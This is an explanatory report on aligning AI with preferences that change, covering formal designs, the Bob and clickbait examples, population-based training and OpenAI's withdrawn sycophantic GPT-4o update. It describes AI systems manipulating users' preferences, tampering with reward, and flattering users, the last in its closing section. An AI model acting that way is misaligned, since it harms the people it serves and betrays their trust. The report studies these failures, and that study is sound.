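# AI that satisfies people's preferences as they stood one step earlier

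## The rule and three ways to build it

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. Most work in the field specifies what people want once, as a reward function (a rule that scores each outcome by how good it is), and then trains a system to bring about high-scoring outcomes. But people's preferences change, and a system that talks with someone every day can change them. One simple rule that addresses both facts is for the system to judge each outcome by what the person wanted just before it acted. The system then reads the person's preferences again before its next action, and repeats this for as long as it runs. In this report, a *reading* is the record of preferences that the system takes before each action.

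Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give an example in which it matters which moment's preferences the AI satisfies. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order her fast food.

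An assistant that serves Alice's wishes of one moment ago orders the fast food. By the time it acts, its latest reading is that she wants a burger, and she gave the instruction to refuse future requests many readings earlier. The assistant follows that instruction only as long as she still wants it to. The one-step delay matters only when her preferences have just changed. If she regrets the burger as the courier rings the bell, her regret does not count against that order, but it does govern the next one.

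### Why judge by the moment before

The rule appeals partly because it protects against manipulation. If the assistant instead scored itself by how satisfied Alice is afterwards, it could do well either by bringing her something better or by making her easier to please. Carroll and colleagues describe how the second could happen. An assistant that learns from Alice's later satisfaction may find that it scores higher by soothing her worries about her health than by urging her to eat well, and so come to support a routine of unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though the Alice who first asked for help might find the outcome horrifying. Under the rule, the assistant judges each action by Alice's preferences before that action, so soothing her doesn't raise that action's score. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard made an early proposal along these lines in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*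 (2014). His AI would evaluate people's futures by the values they hold when it decides, which removes the risk that it will modify them to make them easier to please.

Permanently freezing the standard would also stop the system from gaining by a softer one, but the system would then not follow Alice when she changes her mind. The rule does let it follow her, and so favors *dynamic* over *static* alignment, a choice that is debated. A statically aligned system keeps the goals that people gave it in training, while a dynamically aligned one updates its goals as people change. Similarly, a promise to support the party's candidate may mean supporting Ms Jones or supporting whoever the candidate happens to be. A statically aligned system is like a supporter who keeps canvassing for Ms Jones after the party has replaced her.

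The case for dynamic alignment rests first on how much people change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect the evidence from psychology and economics. Values differ between generations, in step with economic security. Older people put more weight on emotional meaning and close relationships than the young do. Choosing can itself alter preferences, since people often come to value the option they picked more and the one they rejected less, mostly when they had no firm view to begin with. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes two kinds of current methods that ignore these changes. Some adopt one set of values or desired behaviours as a permanent target. Others personalise the assistant by inferring one user's present preferences and aiming at those. Those preferences can change too, so the obvious remedy is to keep re-reading them.

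Carroll and colleagues illustrate what can go wrong without the rule by imagining a therapy chatbot. Its designers learn a reward function from a user, Charlie, at a time when he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, then train the chatbot to score well by that function over long conversations. The chatbot will tend to encourage those patterns, even if Charlie was bound to question them later. Hibbard makes the same point about whole societies in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. He says people would regard living under AI systems that served their old values as a catastrophe, much as nobody today would want to be governed according to the prejudices of past centuries. He grants that letting an AI's goals evolve is risky, but he thinks it riskier to let them diverge far from the values of the people it serves.

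Alice is an awkward case for this argument because she first asked for static alignment. She wanted her assistant to hold her to an old wish against a new one, and she may have had good reason. Kanwal and Tran describe present bias, a well-documented pattern in which people plan to wait for the better reward while both rewards are far off, then switch to the quick one as it comes within reach. On that account, Alice's values may not have changed at all, and she may want the burger only because dinner is closer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes between preference changes that come from learning and those that come from drift or a plain decision to want something else. Learning makes the later preferences better informed, which is a reason to serve them, while the other changes leave them no more informed or rational than the old ones. A system that always serves the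 latest preferences treats all these changes alike. The argument for dynamic alignment is therefore strong for changes that come from learning and much weaker for Alice's wish for a burger.

There is also a case for letting Alice have the burger. Refusing an adult her dinner because of an instruction she gave last spring needs a justification too. A wrong refusal is also harder to correct than wrongly giving in. If the assistant wrongly gives in, Alice can tell it to reinstate her diet tomorrow, but she can't talk it out of a wrong refusal, because she asked it to ignore what she says. This favours re-reading people's preferences wherever a mistake does little lasting harm, which is mostly true of takeaway food.

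### A model in which preferences can change

To see what the rule does over many steps one needs a formal model. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, usually describes a task as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP has four parts: a set of states $S$ that the world can be in; a set of actions $A$; a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$; and a reward function $R(s, a, s')$, which puts a number on that move. For Alice's assistant a state might record what is in her kitchen, and an action might be placing an order. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over the $H$ steps of the task:

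$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)\big]$$

Everything about the world may change in such a model except $R$, the scale that measures it.

Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them. In their *dynamic reward MDP* (DR-MDP), the person has a parameter $\theta_t$ at each step $t$, which determines the reward function $R_{\theta_t}$. The transition function becomes $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, so one action can change both the world and the person. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which $\theta$ has only one possible value.

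Here $\theta_t$ stands for the person's preferences at step $t$. Carroll and colleagues call it a cognitive state and include in it everything that affects the person's evaluations, such as beliefs and emotions. They informally define $R_\theta$ as what the best available method for learning someone's preferences would produce if it were run on the person as they are now. If that method can't distinguish Alice's hunger from her values, $R_\theta$ will reflect both, and so will the behavior of a system that follows it.

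Once $\theta$ can vary, there may be no single best policy. Alice ranks policies differently when she is health-conscious than when she is hungry, and no policy comes top in both rankings. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP of this kind *normatively ambiguous*. To define a best policy for it, the designer has to choose which $\theta$ evaluates each step. Carroll and colleagues argue that the designer still faces this choice after making $\theta$ part of the state and writing a single reward function that depends on it, because every move from $t$ to $t+1$ has a $\theta$ at both ends, $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$.

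The rule judges each outcome by the person's preferences one step earlier. At step $t$, the system reads the preferences $\theta_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$. The world and the person then move on to $s_{t+1}$ and $\theta_{t+1}$, and the system scores this change with $R_{\theta_t}$. The action cannot alter the standard used to score it because the system read $\theta_t$ before acting. The *lag* is the number of steps between a reading and the outcome that the system judges by it, which here is one.

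This timing is easy to miss in the notation. Tom Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), study agents that can tamper with the program that computes their reward. They write the reward at time $t$ as $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, which scores the state at $t$ by the reward function in force at $t$. This looks almost the same as the formula with a lag, but the lag is zero, which removes the protection. The action at $t-1$ comes before both the state and the function, so it can raise its own immediate score by improving the state or by changing the function.

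### Three designs

Stated in words, the rule does not specify how far ahead the system looks or which reading of people's preferences it applies to more distant outcomes. Designers can specify these details in at least three ways.

The **summed design** maximises total satisfaction over many steps and scores each step by the reading taken just before it:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)\big]$$

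Every term has a lag of one and so satisfies the rule. But to plan ahead, the system has to predict later readings, which its own actions help determine. Although the action $a_0$ cannot change $\theta_0$, it can change every later reading, including $\theta_1$, which the system will use to score its next action.

The **one-step design** keeps a single term of that sum and ignores the rest of the future:

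$$\max_{a_t} \; \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\big]$$

The **re-reading planner** looks far ahead but scores the whole future by its latest reading. At step $k$ it searches for the plan that achieves

$$\max_{a_k,\,\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=k}^{k+H-1} R_{\theta_k}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

where $\pi'$ is the policy it would follow after $a_k$. It carries out $a_k$ alone, reads $\theta_{k+1}$, and makes a new plan. The lags inside a plan run from one to $H$, but the system throws the plan away after its first action. If it never took a second reading, it would be a statically aligned system with $\theta_0$ as its permanent goal.

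With $H = 1$, the three formulas choose the same action. With a longer horizon, the summed design and the planner differ only if the person's preferences can change. The one-step design can differ from both even if those preferences never change, whenever an action satisfies them less now but more later.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the designs can differ. An assistant has three evenings with Alice and can do one thing on each. Alice starts out worried about her health, and while worried she values a salad at 2, a home-cooked dinner at 4 and a burger at −5. Home cooking first requires a lesson, which takes one evening and is worth 0. The assistant can also spend an evening persuading her that her diet is fine, which is also worth 0. She then stays relaxed and values a burger at 5, more than any other meal.

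| Plan from the first evening | Summed design | One-step design | Re-reading planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad every evening | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | **2** | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| Cooking lesson, then home-cooked dinners | 0 + 4 + 4 = 8 | 0 | **0 + 4 + 4 = 8** |
| Persuade her to relax, then burgers | **0 + 5 + 5 = 10** | 0 | 0 − 5 − 5 = −10 |

The one-step assistant orders a salad every night, because the lesson is never worthwhile within a single evening. The planner books the lesson. The summed assistant talks Alice out of her worries. This doesn't break the rule at any step, because she wants each burger just before it arrives.

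The formal literature already distinguishes these designs. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for DR-MDPs. Their "real-time reward" has exactly the same formula as the summed design, and their "myopic reward" has the same formula as the one-step design. In DR-MDP notation, the reward at step $t$ covers the move from $t$ to $t+1$, so the person's preferences at $t$ are both their present preferences and the ones from just before the outcome. "Real time" and "one step earlier" therefore refer to the same preferences. People usually defend real-time reward by arguing that each moment belongs to the self who lives through it, and myopic reward by arguing that a system that ignores the future cannot plan to change it.

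The planner has a separate origin. Everitt and colleagues credit its central idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 proposed that an agent able to rewrite its own code should evaluate simulated futures with its current reward function. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) lists further versions from 2011 and 2012. These proposals were about a machine's own reward function. Hibbard's proposal, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, replaces that function with people's values and adds the re-reading. Periodic redefinition of the AI's goals is built into the system and happens whether or not its current goals favour it. If the AI could decide, it might well choose not to update. Carroll and colleagues give the planner's formula in an appendix and call it essentially identical to one of Everitt's procedures. Their paper therefore contains all three formulas,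 but as separate objectives. Treating them as three ways of building one rule combines those formulas with Hibbard's proposal.

Carroll and colleagues interpret existing products as close to two of the designs, but stress that the match depends on simplifying assumptions. Chatbots that learn from people's ratings of single replies resemble the one-step design, as do the many recommender systems that pick whatever a user is most likely to click on next. A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over a long series of videos is closer to the summed design, since each click records what the user wanted at that moment and the system adds up the clicks.

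## Bob and the conspiracy videos: adding up satisfaction over many steps

Carroll and colleagues test the summed design, which they call real-time reward, on a man named Bob. Bob starts with his *natural* preferences but can acquire *influenced* ones, which make him a conspiracy theorist. At each step, a video service either shows him a conspiracy video, which gives him influenced preferences at the next step, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural ones. A conspiracy video scores −100 under his natural preferences and +100 under his influenced ones.

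Each version of Bob also has preferences about what the service shows the other. Natural Bob wants it never to show him conspiracy videos, even if he somehow became a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob wants it always to show him them, even if he stopped being one, so no policy can rank highest under both sets of preferences.

Let doing nothing score 0 for the moment. Before the first video the service reads natural preferences, so that video costs 100. The video changes Bob, so the next reading finds influenced preferences, and the second video gains 100. So does every video after it. Over $H$ steps, a service that always influences Bob collects

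$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

and a service that never does collects 0. With one step to plan for, influence loses by 100. With two the totals tie. From three steps on influence wins, and its lead grows by 100 with every further step. Mixed plans do no better. Starting late forgoes some of the gains, and a pause turns Bob back to natural, so that the service has to pay for his conversion again.

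The AI follows the rule with every one of these videos. It gives natural Bob's objection full weight, but only for the first video, because after that Bob no longer has his natural preferences.

A milder example comes from a cooking game in which a robot and a person make soup together. Each soup takes three deliveries of onions and one of a plate, and Carroll and colleagues assume that people come to enjoy whichever job they do. The person starts out enjoying only the plates, but someone who enjoyed only the onions would get up to two more points of enjoyment from each soup, because there are more onions to carry. A robot that maximises real-time reward therefore has reason to stand in front of the plates until the person gives up and fetches onions. The robot does this without lying, and the person ends up enjoying the work. When Carroll and colleagues wrote, it was still an open empirical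 question whether commercial recommenders that learn from long runs of clicks had found strategies of this sort.

### Using older readings

If the trouble is that Bob's new preferences count too soon, a designer might delay when they count. Suppose the service scores each step by a reading of his preferences $k$ steps older than the latest one, an extra lag of $k$. The calculation below extends an example from Carroll and colleagues, who do not vary the lag. It assumes that Bob had his natural preferences at every step before the first video.

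The first $k+1$ videos now cost 100 each, because the service scores all of them by readings of natural Bob. The remaining $H-k-1$ videos gain 100 each. The total is

$$-100(k+1) + 100(H-k-1) = 100\,[H - 2(k+1)]$$

so influence pays when $H > 2(k+1)$. With $k=1$ that means from the fifth step on.

| Steps so far | Latest reading: score of this video | Running total | Extra lag of 1: score of this video | Running total |
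|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | +100 | 0 | −100 | −200 |
| 3 | +100 | **100** | +100 | −100 |
| 4 | +100 | 200 | +100 | 0 |
| 5 | +100 | 300 | +100 | **100** |

A longer lag postpones the manipulation but doesn't prevent it. If the service shows one video a day and uses readings of Bob's preferences that are a year older than the latest, converting him still gives a higher total satisfaction once the service plans 733 days ahead, or just over two years.

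A designer who knows how many steps the task has can choose a lag long enough to block the influence. For a ten-step task, an extra lag of four steps is enough, because the first five videos then lose as much satisfaction as the last five gain. But for the first half of the task, the service would be satisfying preferences Bob had before the task began. If Bob changed his mind for his own reasons, the service would also keep satisfying his old preferences for another four steps. If the lag is as long as the whole task, the result is static alignment.

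Scoring inaction as zero makes little difference. Carroll and colleagues retell the example with what they call an identical structure, in which inaction scores 10 by the first set of preferences and −100 by the second. With those numbers, constant influence still overtakes inaction at the third step under the latest reading and at the fifth under $k=1$.

With $k=1$ and five days to plan for, the best plan is to show Bob a video on the first, third and fifth days and leave him alone in between. This earns 120, against 100 for a video every day and 50 for none. Each quiet day returns Bob to his natural preferences, so he hates every video when he sees it. But the service scores the third-day video by his preferences on the second day, when the first video had just converted him. At this horizon, the service therefore repeatedly shows Bob what he currently detests and counts it as a success,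 which it would never do if it used his latest preferences.

### Influence incentives

To say that a system influenced someone, one has to say what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare it with an *inaction policy*, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which does nothing at every step. Write $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ for the sequence of preferences that a person passes through. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over such sequences when the system does nothing, $\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if it produces a different distribution:

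$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person. Without influence, Bob would stay in his natural state throughout. Over two steps, with doing nothing scored at 0, inaction ties for best, so there is no influence incentive. Over three steps, there is an incentive because every best policy influences Bob.

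The word "incentive" is broader here than in everyday speech because it covers side effects. For example, an objective that rewards a system only for acting unpredictably creates an influence incentive by this definition if random behaviour happens to change people's preferences. Researchers studying agents' incentives have usually left out such accidental effects, assuming they are less harmful than deliberate steering. Carroll and colleagues include them because both accidental and deliberate influence can change a person's preferences for the worse.

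They then prove that the summed design creates an influence incentive in a whole class of cases, provided that it looks far enough ahead. In this class there are finitely many states, actions have certain effects, and the person can have only two sets of preferences, the original $\theta_0$ and an influenced $\theta'$. A particular action in some reachable state turns the first into the second, and nothing turns it back. The proof uses the average satisfaction per step in the long run:

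$$\bar r(\pi, s, \theta) = \lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{u_0 + u_1 + \dots + u_{h-1}}{h}$$

where $u_t$ is the score of step $t$ by the latest reading, when the system starts in state $s$ with a person whose preferences are $\theta$ and follows $\pi$. Let $s'$ be the state just after the influence and $\Pi_0$ the set of policies that never influence the person. Theorem 1 states that if some policy $\pi$ satisfies

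$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta') - \max_{\pi_0 \in \Pi_0} \bar r(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_0) > \varepsilon$$

for a positive $\varepsilon$, then the summed design has an influence incentive at a sufficiently long horizon. In words, if a system can keep the changed person more satisfied on average than it could ever keep the original person, then a system that plans far enough ahead will change them.

The proof uses the same arithmetic as Bob's case. Suppose the system takes the quickest route to influencing the person and then follows $\pi$. The route may reduce satisfaction, but it has a fixed number of steps, so the loss divided by $h$ approaches zero as $h$ grows. For large enough $h$, the system's average lead over any policy that leaves the person alone therefore exceeds $\varepsilon$, and its total lead exceeds $\varepsilon h$. There are only finitely many such policies, so the system outperforms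 all of them when the horizon is long enough.

The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, because doing nothing returns him to his original preferences, but the direct calculation still gives the answer. The condition about averages also matters, because if influenced Bob scored everything at −100, converting him would not increase total satisfaction over any horizon.

A fixed extra lag doesn't change the conclusion, for the same reason that the loss along the route doesn't. Policies that never influence the person keep the same scores, since old and new readings agree. For a policy that does influence the person, the system scores $k$ more steps by the original preferences. If the two sets of preferences never differ by more than $D$ points about a single step, this lowers the total by at most $kD$, and a loss confined to finitely many steps doesn't affect a long-run average. If the influencing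 policy's lead grows by $\varepsilon$ a step, it makes up the loss in about $kD/\varepsilon$ further steps. For Bob, $D$ is 200 and the lead grows by 100 a step, so each extra step of lag adds a delay of two steps, which agrees with the formula $H > 2(k+1)$.

Extra lag works better against influence whose benefits fade. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, doing nothing scores 1 at every step, while influence scores −10 at each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on downwards. Influence has the higher total only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. With one extra step of lag, the 9 becomes another −10, and the total for influence is always at least 5 points below the total for doing nothing. So using older preferences can protect people from enthusiasms they would soon tire of, but it offers little protection from a lasting conversion, which is worse.

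### The same numbers with a different story

Most readers will feel that the video service wrongs Bob. Carroll and colleagues test that feeling by retelling the story with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energises her, or leave her alone, in which case she stays tired. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100, and when energised, she scores it at +100. With three or more steps to plan for, a trainer that maximises the sum of these scores nudges her every time. A good trainer may well do the same, but it may also be paternalistic, since Diana could have sound reasons for wanting an evening on the couch.

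The scores don't distinguish the trainer from the video service. If nudging Diana is right and converting Bob is wrong, a system that might face either of them will treat one of them wrongly, whatever objective it computes from the scores alone. One could object that the model is incomplete, and that a fuller one would record the difference between the cases, perhaps that Bob came to believe falsehoods while Diana only became more active. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is part of the problem, but they doubt that anyone could list everything relevant in advance, and they think real methods for learning preferences could plausibly return near-identical numbers for cases like these. They seem right about any system with as broad a role as a general assistant, though a designer who builds only personal trainers could reasonably decide by hand whether to allow the nudging.

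A longer lag has limited benefit because it slows good and bad influence equally. It postpones Diana's workouts by exactly as many steps as Bob's conversion.

A defender of real-time reward can reject the first step and hold that, if the scores are correct, the service ought to convert Bob, because his influenced self gets more out of the videos than his natural self loses. Carroll and colleagues answer that this view depends on two contested assumptions. The first is that satisfaction adds up over time, which they also assume in the objectives they compare. The second is that a point awarded by one self is worth as much as a point awarded by another, and they try to stay neutral on that.

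If natural Bob dreads years as a conspiracy theorist, his score for the first video may be too mild. He could change it to −100 for every step ahead, and then influencing him would no longer give the higher total. But influenced Bob could raise his own scores in response, natural Bob could respond in turn, and this could continue indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting, in which people misreport how much they care to sway the result.

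A smaller example of theirs challenges the second assumption more strongly. Under a person's original preferences, doing nothing scores 5 and influence scores 0. Under the influenced preferences, doing nothing scores 25 and influence scores 20. The person prefers that the system do nothing, by 5 points, whether or not they have been influenced. Yet over ten steps, doing nothing totals 50, while influencing the person at every step but the last totals 185. A system that maximizes the sum would therefore choose influence, because the influenced preferences give both options higher scores.

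The influenced scores are the original ones with 20 added. If the system could not change people, adding a constant to their scores would not change its choices. *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, an undated online essay, uses this observation to build a test for manipulation. The test rescales the possible preferences in ways that ought not to matter and checks whether the person's final values depend on the rescaling. If they do, the AI has probably been steering the person towards whichever values are easiest to score well on. The essay also explains that the test can miss an AI that turns people into yes-men who agree to anything it suggests. The AI would have reason to do this under almost any scaling, so the final values would look stable. The test is also a weak guide to what is wrong with Bob's case, because it would flag Diana's trainer just as readily.

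### What counts as doing nothing

It is much less clear what doing nothing means for a video service than for a personal trainer, who can just keep quiet. Nobody would run a service that showed a blank screen, and we can only guess what Bob would do with his evening instead. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count serving ordinary news as doing nothing, because a site that ranks stories by upvotes would probably serve it by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* raises the same problem with defining people's preferences as those they would have had without the AI's interference, since it is not obvious how to work out what those are.

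A clear baseline can still be a bad one. Suppose that all Bob's friends trade conspiracy videos and that he would have become a believer within the month. Becoming a believer is then his natural evolution, and a service that prevents it by showing him a decent documentary influences him under the definition. The definition measures departure from a default, whether or not the default is good, so an objective that forbids all influence would forbid the documentary too.

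Carroll and colleagues reply that the inaction policy remains useful for theoretical analysis, and that several earlier projects have approximated it in practice. They add that designers should be even more careful about influence where it is especially hard to say what doing nothing would mean. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't give the designer of a video service a way to measure influence.

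Kanwal and Tran propose a cap, $\delta_{\max}$, on how far a system may shift someone's preferences at any one step, and a budget, $B$, for the total shift over the whole period. The standard they apply varies with the setting. In some settings it may be minimal intervention, while in education, where the aim is to change the pupil, it might be a comparison with a human tutor. A tight enough cap on single steps would rule out a video that converts Bob in one evening, however much his later self enjoyed the rest of the series. No choice of lag rules out such a video at every horizon. But it is harder to choose a comparison for Bob than for a pupil. A friend with strong opinions, a librarian and a television scheduler would each leave him with somewhat different tastes, so how much the service has influenced him depends on which of them the designer picks.

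## Clickbait and flattering chatbots: looking one step ahead

A video service built on the one-step design would never convert Bob, because the first conspiracy video lowers its score by 100 and the score doesn't count the later videos that would make up the loss. The service also has no incentive to keep his preferences as they are, since his next preferences don't affect its score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider this combination often preferable. They want neither an algorithm that is rewarded for changing people's preferences nor one that shields those preferences from good arguments and evidence.

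The design's weakness is that it ignores later harm as well as later gain. Suppose Bob's friends turn him into a conspiracy theorist one evening. The service then shows him a conspiracy video, which scores +100 under his new preferences. In the model, a quiet evening would have returned him to his natural preferences, but the video keeps him a conspiracy theorist, and so does the next one.

### Clickbait

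Carroll and colleagues use the example of a service that recommends either ordinary news or clickbait to show that a system can be rewarded for influencing users even when it looks only one step ahead. While users trust the service, clickbait brings a higher immediate reward, but it leaves them disillusioned about the quality of the recommendations, and from then on they get less out of the service. In the text beside their diagram, they describe the one-step design as choosing clickbait every time, but in their tables of best policies, it switches to news once the user is disillusioned.

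In an example with invented numbers, a trusting user scores clickbait at 3 and news at 2. A disillusioned user scores clickbait at −1 and news at 0, and a day of news restores their trust. The one-step design alternates between clickbait and news, starting with clickbait, and earns 15 over ten days. News every day would earn 20. The design misses this better plan because it compares only the current day's scores, so it picks clickbait whenever the user trusts it.

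More generally, let $c$ and $n$ be a trusting user's scores for clickbait and news, and $d$ a disillusioned user's score for news. The one-step design serves clickbait when $c > n$. A day of clickbait and a day of news to repair the damage earn $c + d$, and two days of news earn $2n$. Serving clickbait is therefore a mistake that the design will make whenever

$$n < c < 2n - d$$

The summed design, planning for the same ten days, earns 21 by serving news for nine days and clickbait on the last. It switches because on the last day it has no later satisfaction to lose. The best policy in the tables has the same form. If the service instead always looks a fixed number of days ahead, it never reaches a last day and keeps serving news, and two days ahead is enough for this.

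However, looking further ahead does not help the re-reading planner. It scores all ten days by the preferences of the user who still trusts it, so ten days of clickbait appear to be worth 30 and ten days of news 20. It serves clickbait, reads that the user is disillusioned, and switches to news for a day, as the one-step design does. To avoid clickbait, a system has to look ahead and also score later days by later readings of the user's preferences, but a system that does both has a reason to convert Bob.

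YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues report that the company's tests supported the idea that clickbait harms engagement in the long run.

### Influence as an aim or a by-product

Disillusioning people is not the clickbait service's goal. Everitt and colleagues proposed an exact test, discussed by Carroll and colleagues, for whether a system has an incentive to influence a person's preferences. The system has an *instrumental control incentive* over those preferences if directly controlling how they develop, in addition to taking its usual actions, would let it achieve a different score from its best ordinary policy. Influencing the preferences is then a way for the system to achieve its objective.

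The one-step design has no such incentive, because $\theta_{t+1}$ does not appear in its score and controlling it would gain nothing. The summed design could use that control to give Bob his influenced preferences without losing 100 on the first video. Converting Bob raises the summed design's score, whereas disillusionment is only a side effect of the one-step design. Both count as influence under the broader definition in the previous section, provided that we follow the person for longer than the single step used in the one-step design.

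In 2022 Farquhar and colleagues formalised the common assumption that influence is less harmful as a by-product than when it is deliberate. They call a setting *stable* when this assumption holds, and their own simulated recommender system was not stable. Carroll and colleagues add that stability looks hard to check in practice. The assumption has some merit, since a system that does not aim at influence will not search for cleverer ways to exert it. But nothing steers such a system away from harm either, and the feature that makes clickbait score well is also what makes it harmful.

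### What a longer horizon changes

Researchers have given conflicting advice about horizons, meaning how far ahead a system counts rewards. Krueger and colleagues argue for short ones, because a learner with a short horizon does not account for what it could gain later by changing its users. Others have constructed examples in which a one-step horizon still leads a system to influence its users, or have suggested lengthening the horizon to remove that influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects.

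A system that trains on episodes shorter than $N$ steps cannot carry out a strategy that takes $N$ steps, so it cannot discover one. This rules out some harmful strategies, such as gradually building an addictive habit, and some useful ones, such as teaching a difficult concept. But if a one-step system serves the same person for months, its separate choices can still add up to a large change, even without a long-term strategy.

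With a longer horizon, the AI also has more time to make up for what it loses by influencing someone, so the summed design converts Bob only when it plans at least three steps ahead.

The remaining effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon lets the system take long-term costs into account. This helps only if the harm eventually lowers the score. Disillusioned readers get less out of the service, so a long enough horizon will include that loss. But Bob is delighted with his videos after his conversion, so the system won't count the conversion as a loss however long its horizon is.

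| Kind of influence | Looking one step ahead | Looking far ahead and scoring by later readings |
|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | Serves it while the user trusts the service | Avoids it, except at the very end of a fixed task |
| Converting Bob | Refuses, because the first video costs 100 | Converts him from three steps on |
| Building an addictive habit | Cannot plan it | May find that it pays |

The conflicting recommendations therefore concern different kinds of influence. Bob's case is a reason to shorten the horizon, while clickbait is a reason to lengthen it. A recommender can do both kinds of harm, so preventing one may introduce the other. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a service that stops recommending clickbait when its designers lengthen the horizon, but then learns to make its users addicted.

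They also construct a case in which the better choice changes with every step added to the horizon. Influence earns 1 at each step, while leaving the person alone earns almost nothing at first and then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Influence therefore earns more in total at every odd horizon and less at every even one. They consider such patterns very unlikely in practice, but the example shows that there is no general threshold beyond which a horizon is safe.

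### Keeping a learner short-sighted

A designer who wants a one-step system must also make sure training produces one. Krueger and colleagues tested whether training does so with a game in which an agent plays against its past self. At each step the agent either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its reward by ½ at that step and raises it by 1 at the next.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
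|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

An agent that cares only about the current step should always defect, because defecting is better by ½ in both rows. It then earns −½ at every step, while steady cooperation would earn 0. Cooperation is the warning sign here, because an agent that cooperates accepts a lower reward now to improve its own future circumstances, as the summed design does when it converts Bob.

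Ordinary learners trained on immediate reward passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies their settings. Each learner still trained only on its immediate reward, but many now cooperated, especially when the population was large and replacement was frequent. A learner that has been cooperating is collecting the benefits when learners are chosen for copying, so it is more likely to be copied.

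Cooperation could appear even without any selection. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is, cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs when looking one step ahead. The learner had no access to its previous move and usually repeated it, so its estimates came mostly from cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting after defecting, which earns −½. Cooperating could therefore look about as good as defecting, although it is worse whatever the previous move was.

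A recommender could make the same mistake with people like Bob. If it learns from average clicks and has been showing conspiracy videos to everyone, most of its users will already be converts, and it will infer that people want conspiracy videos. The one-step design guards against this error because it reads natural Bob's preferences before acting, and the video is worth −100 to him, whatever the average viewer thinks of it.

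Reading preferences first does not guard against selection between systems. A company that tests several versions of a recommender on its users for a month, and keeps the one that brings people back most often, does something similar to population-based training. The company may favour a version that has changed its users in profitable ways, even if every version was trained only on single clicks.

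Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing an article raises the reader's interest in its topic, and readers become less loyal when the top article interests them less. Population-based training made the service's predictions accurate sooner. It also made the mix of readers change faster, and readers' interests change both faster and more overall. Some change occurs in the simulation whatever the learner does, so only the extra change counts as evidence. That extra change appeared only among learners that predicted clicks with more than 60% accuracy. Less accurate learners caused less change than those without population-based training. This suggests that the problem grows as systems improve.

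The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that the effects of its actions fall to another learner. This greatly reduced cooperation in the game but did not work well in the news simulation.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

A chatbot's counterpart to the click is the thumbs-up a user can give a reply. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, trained partly on such ratings, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI gives its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

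OpenAI trains its models by rating their responses with several reward signals and making highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover several qualities, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

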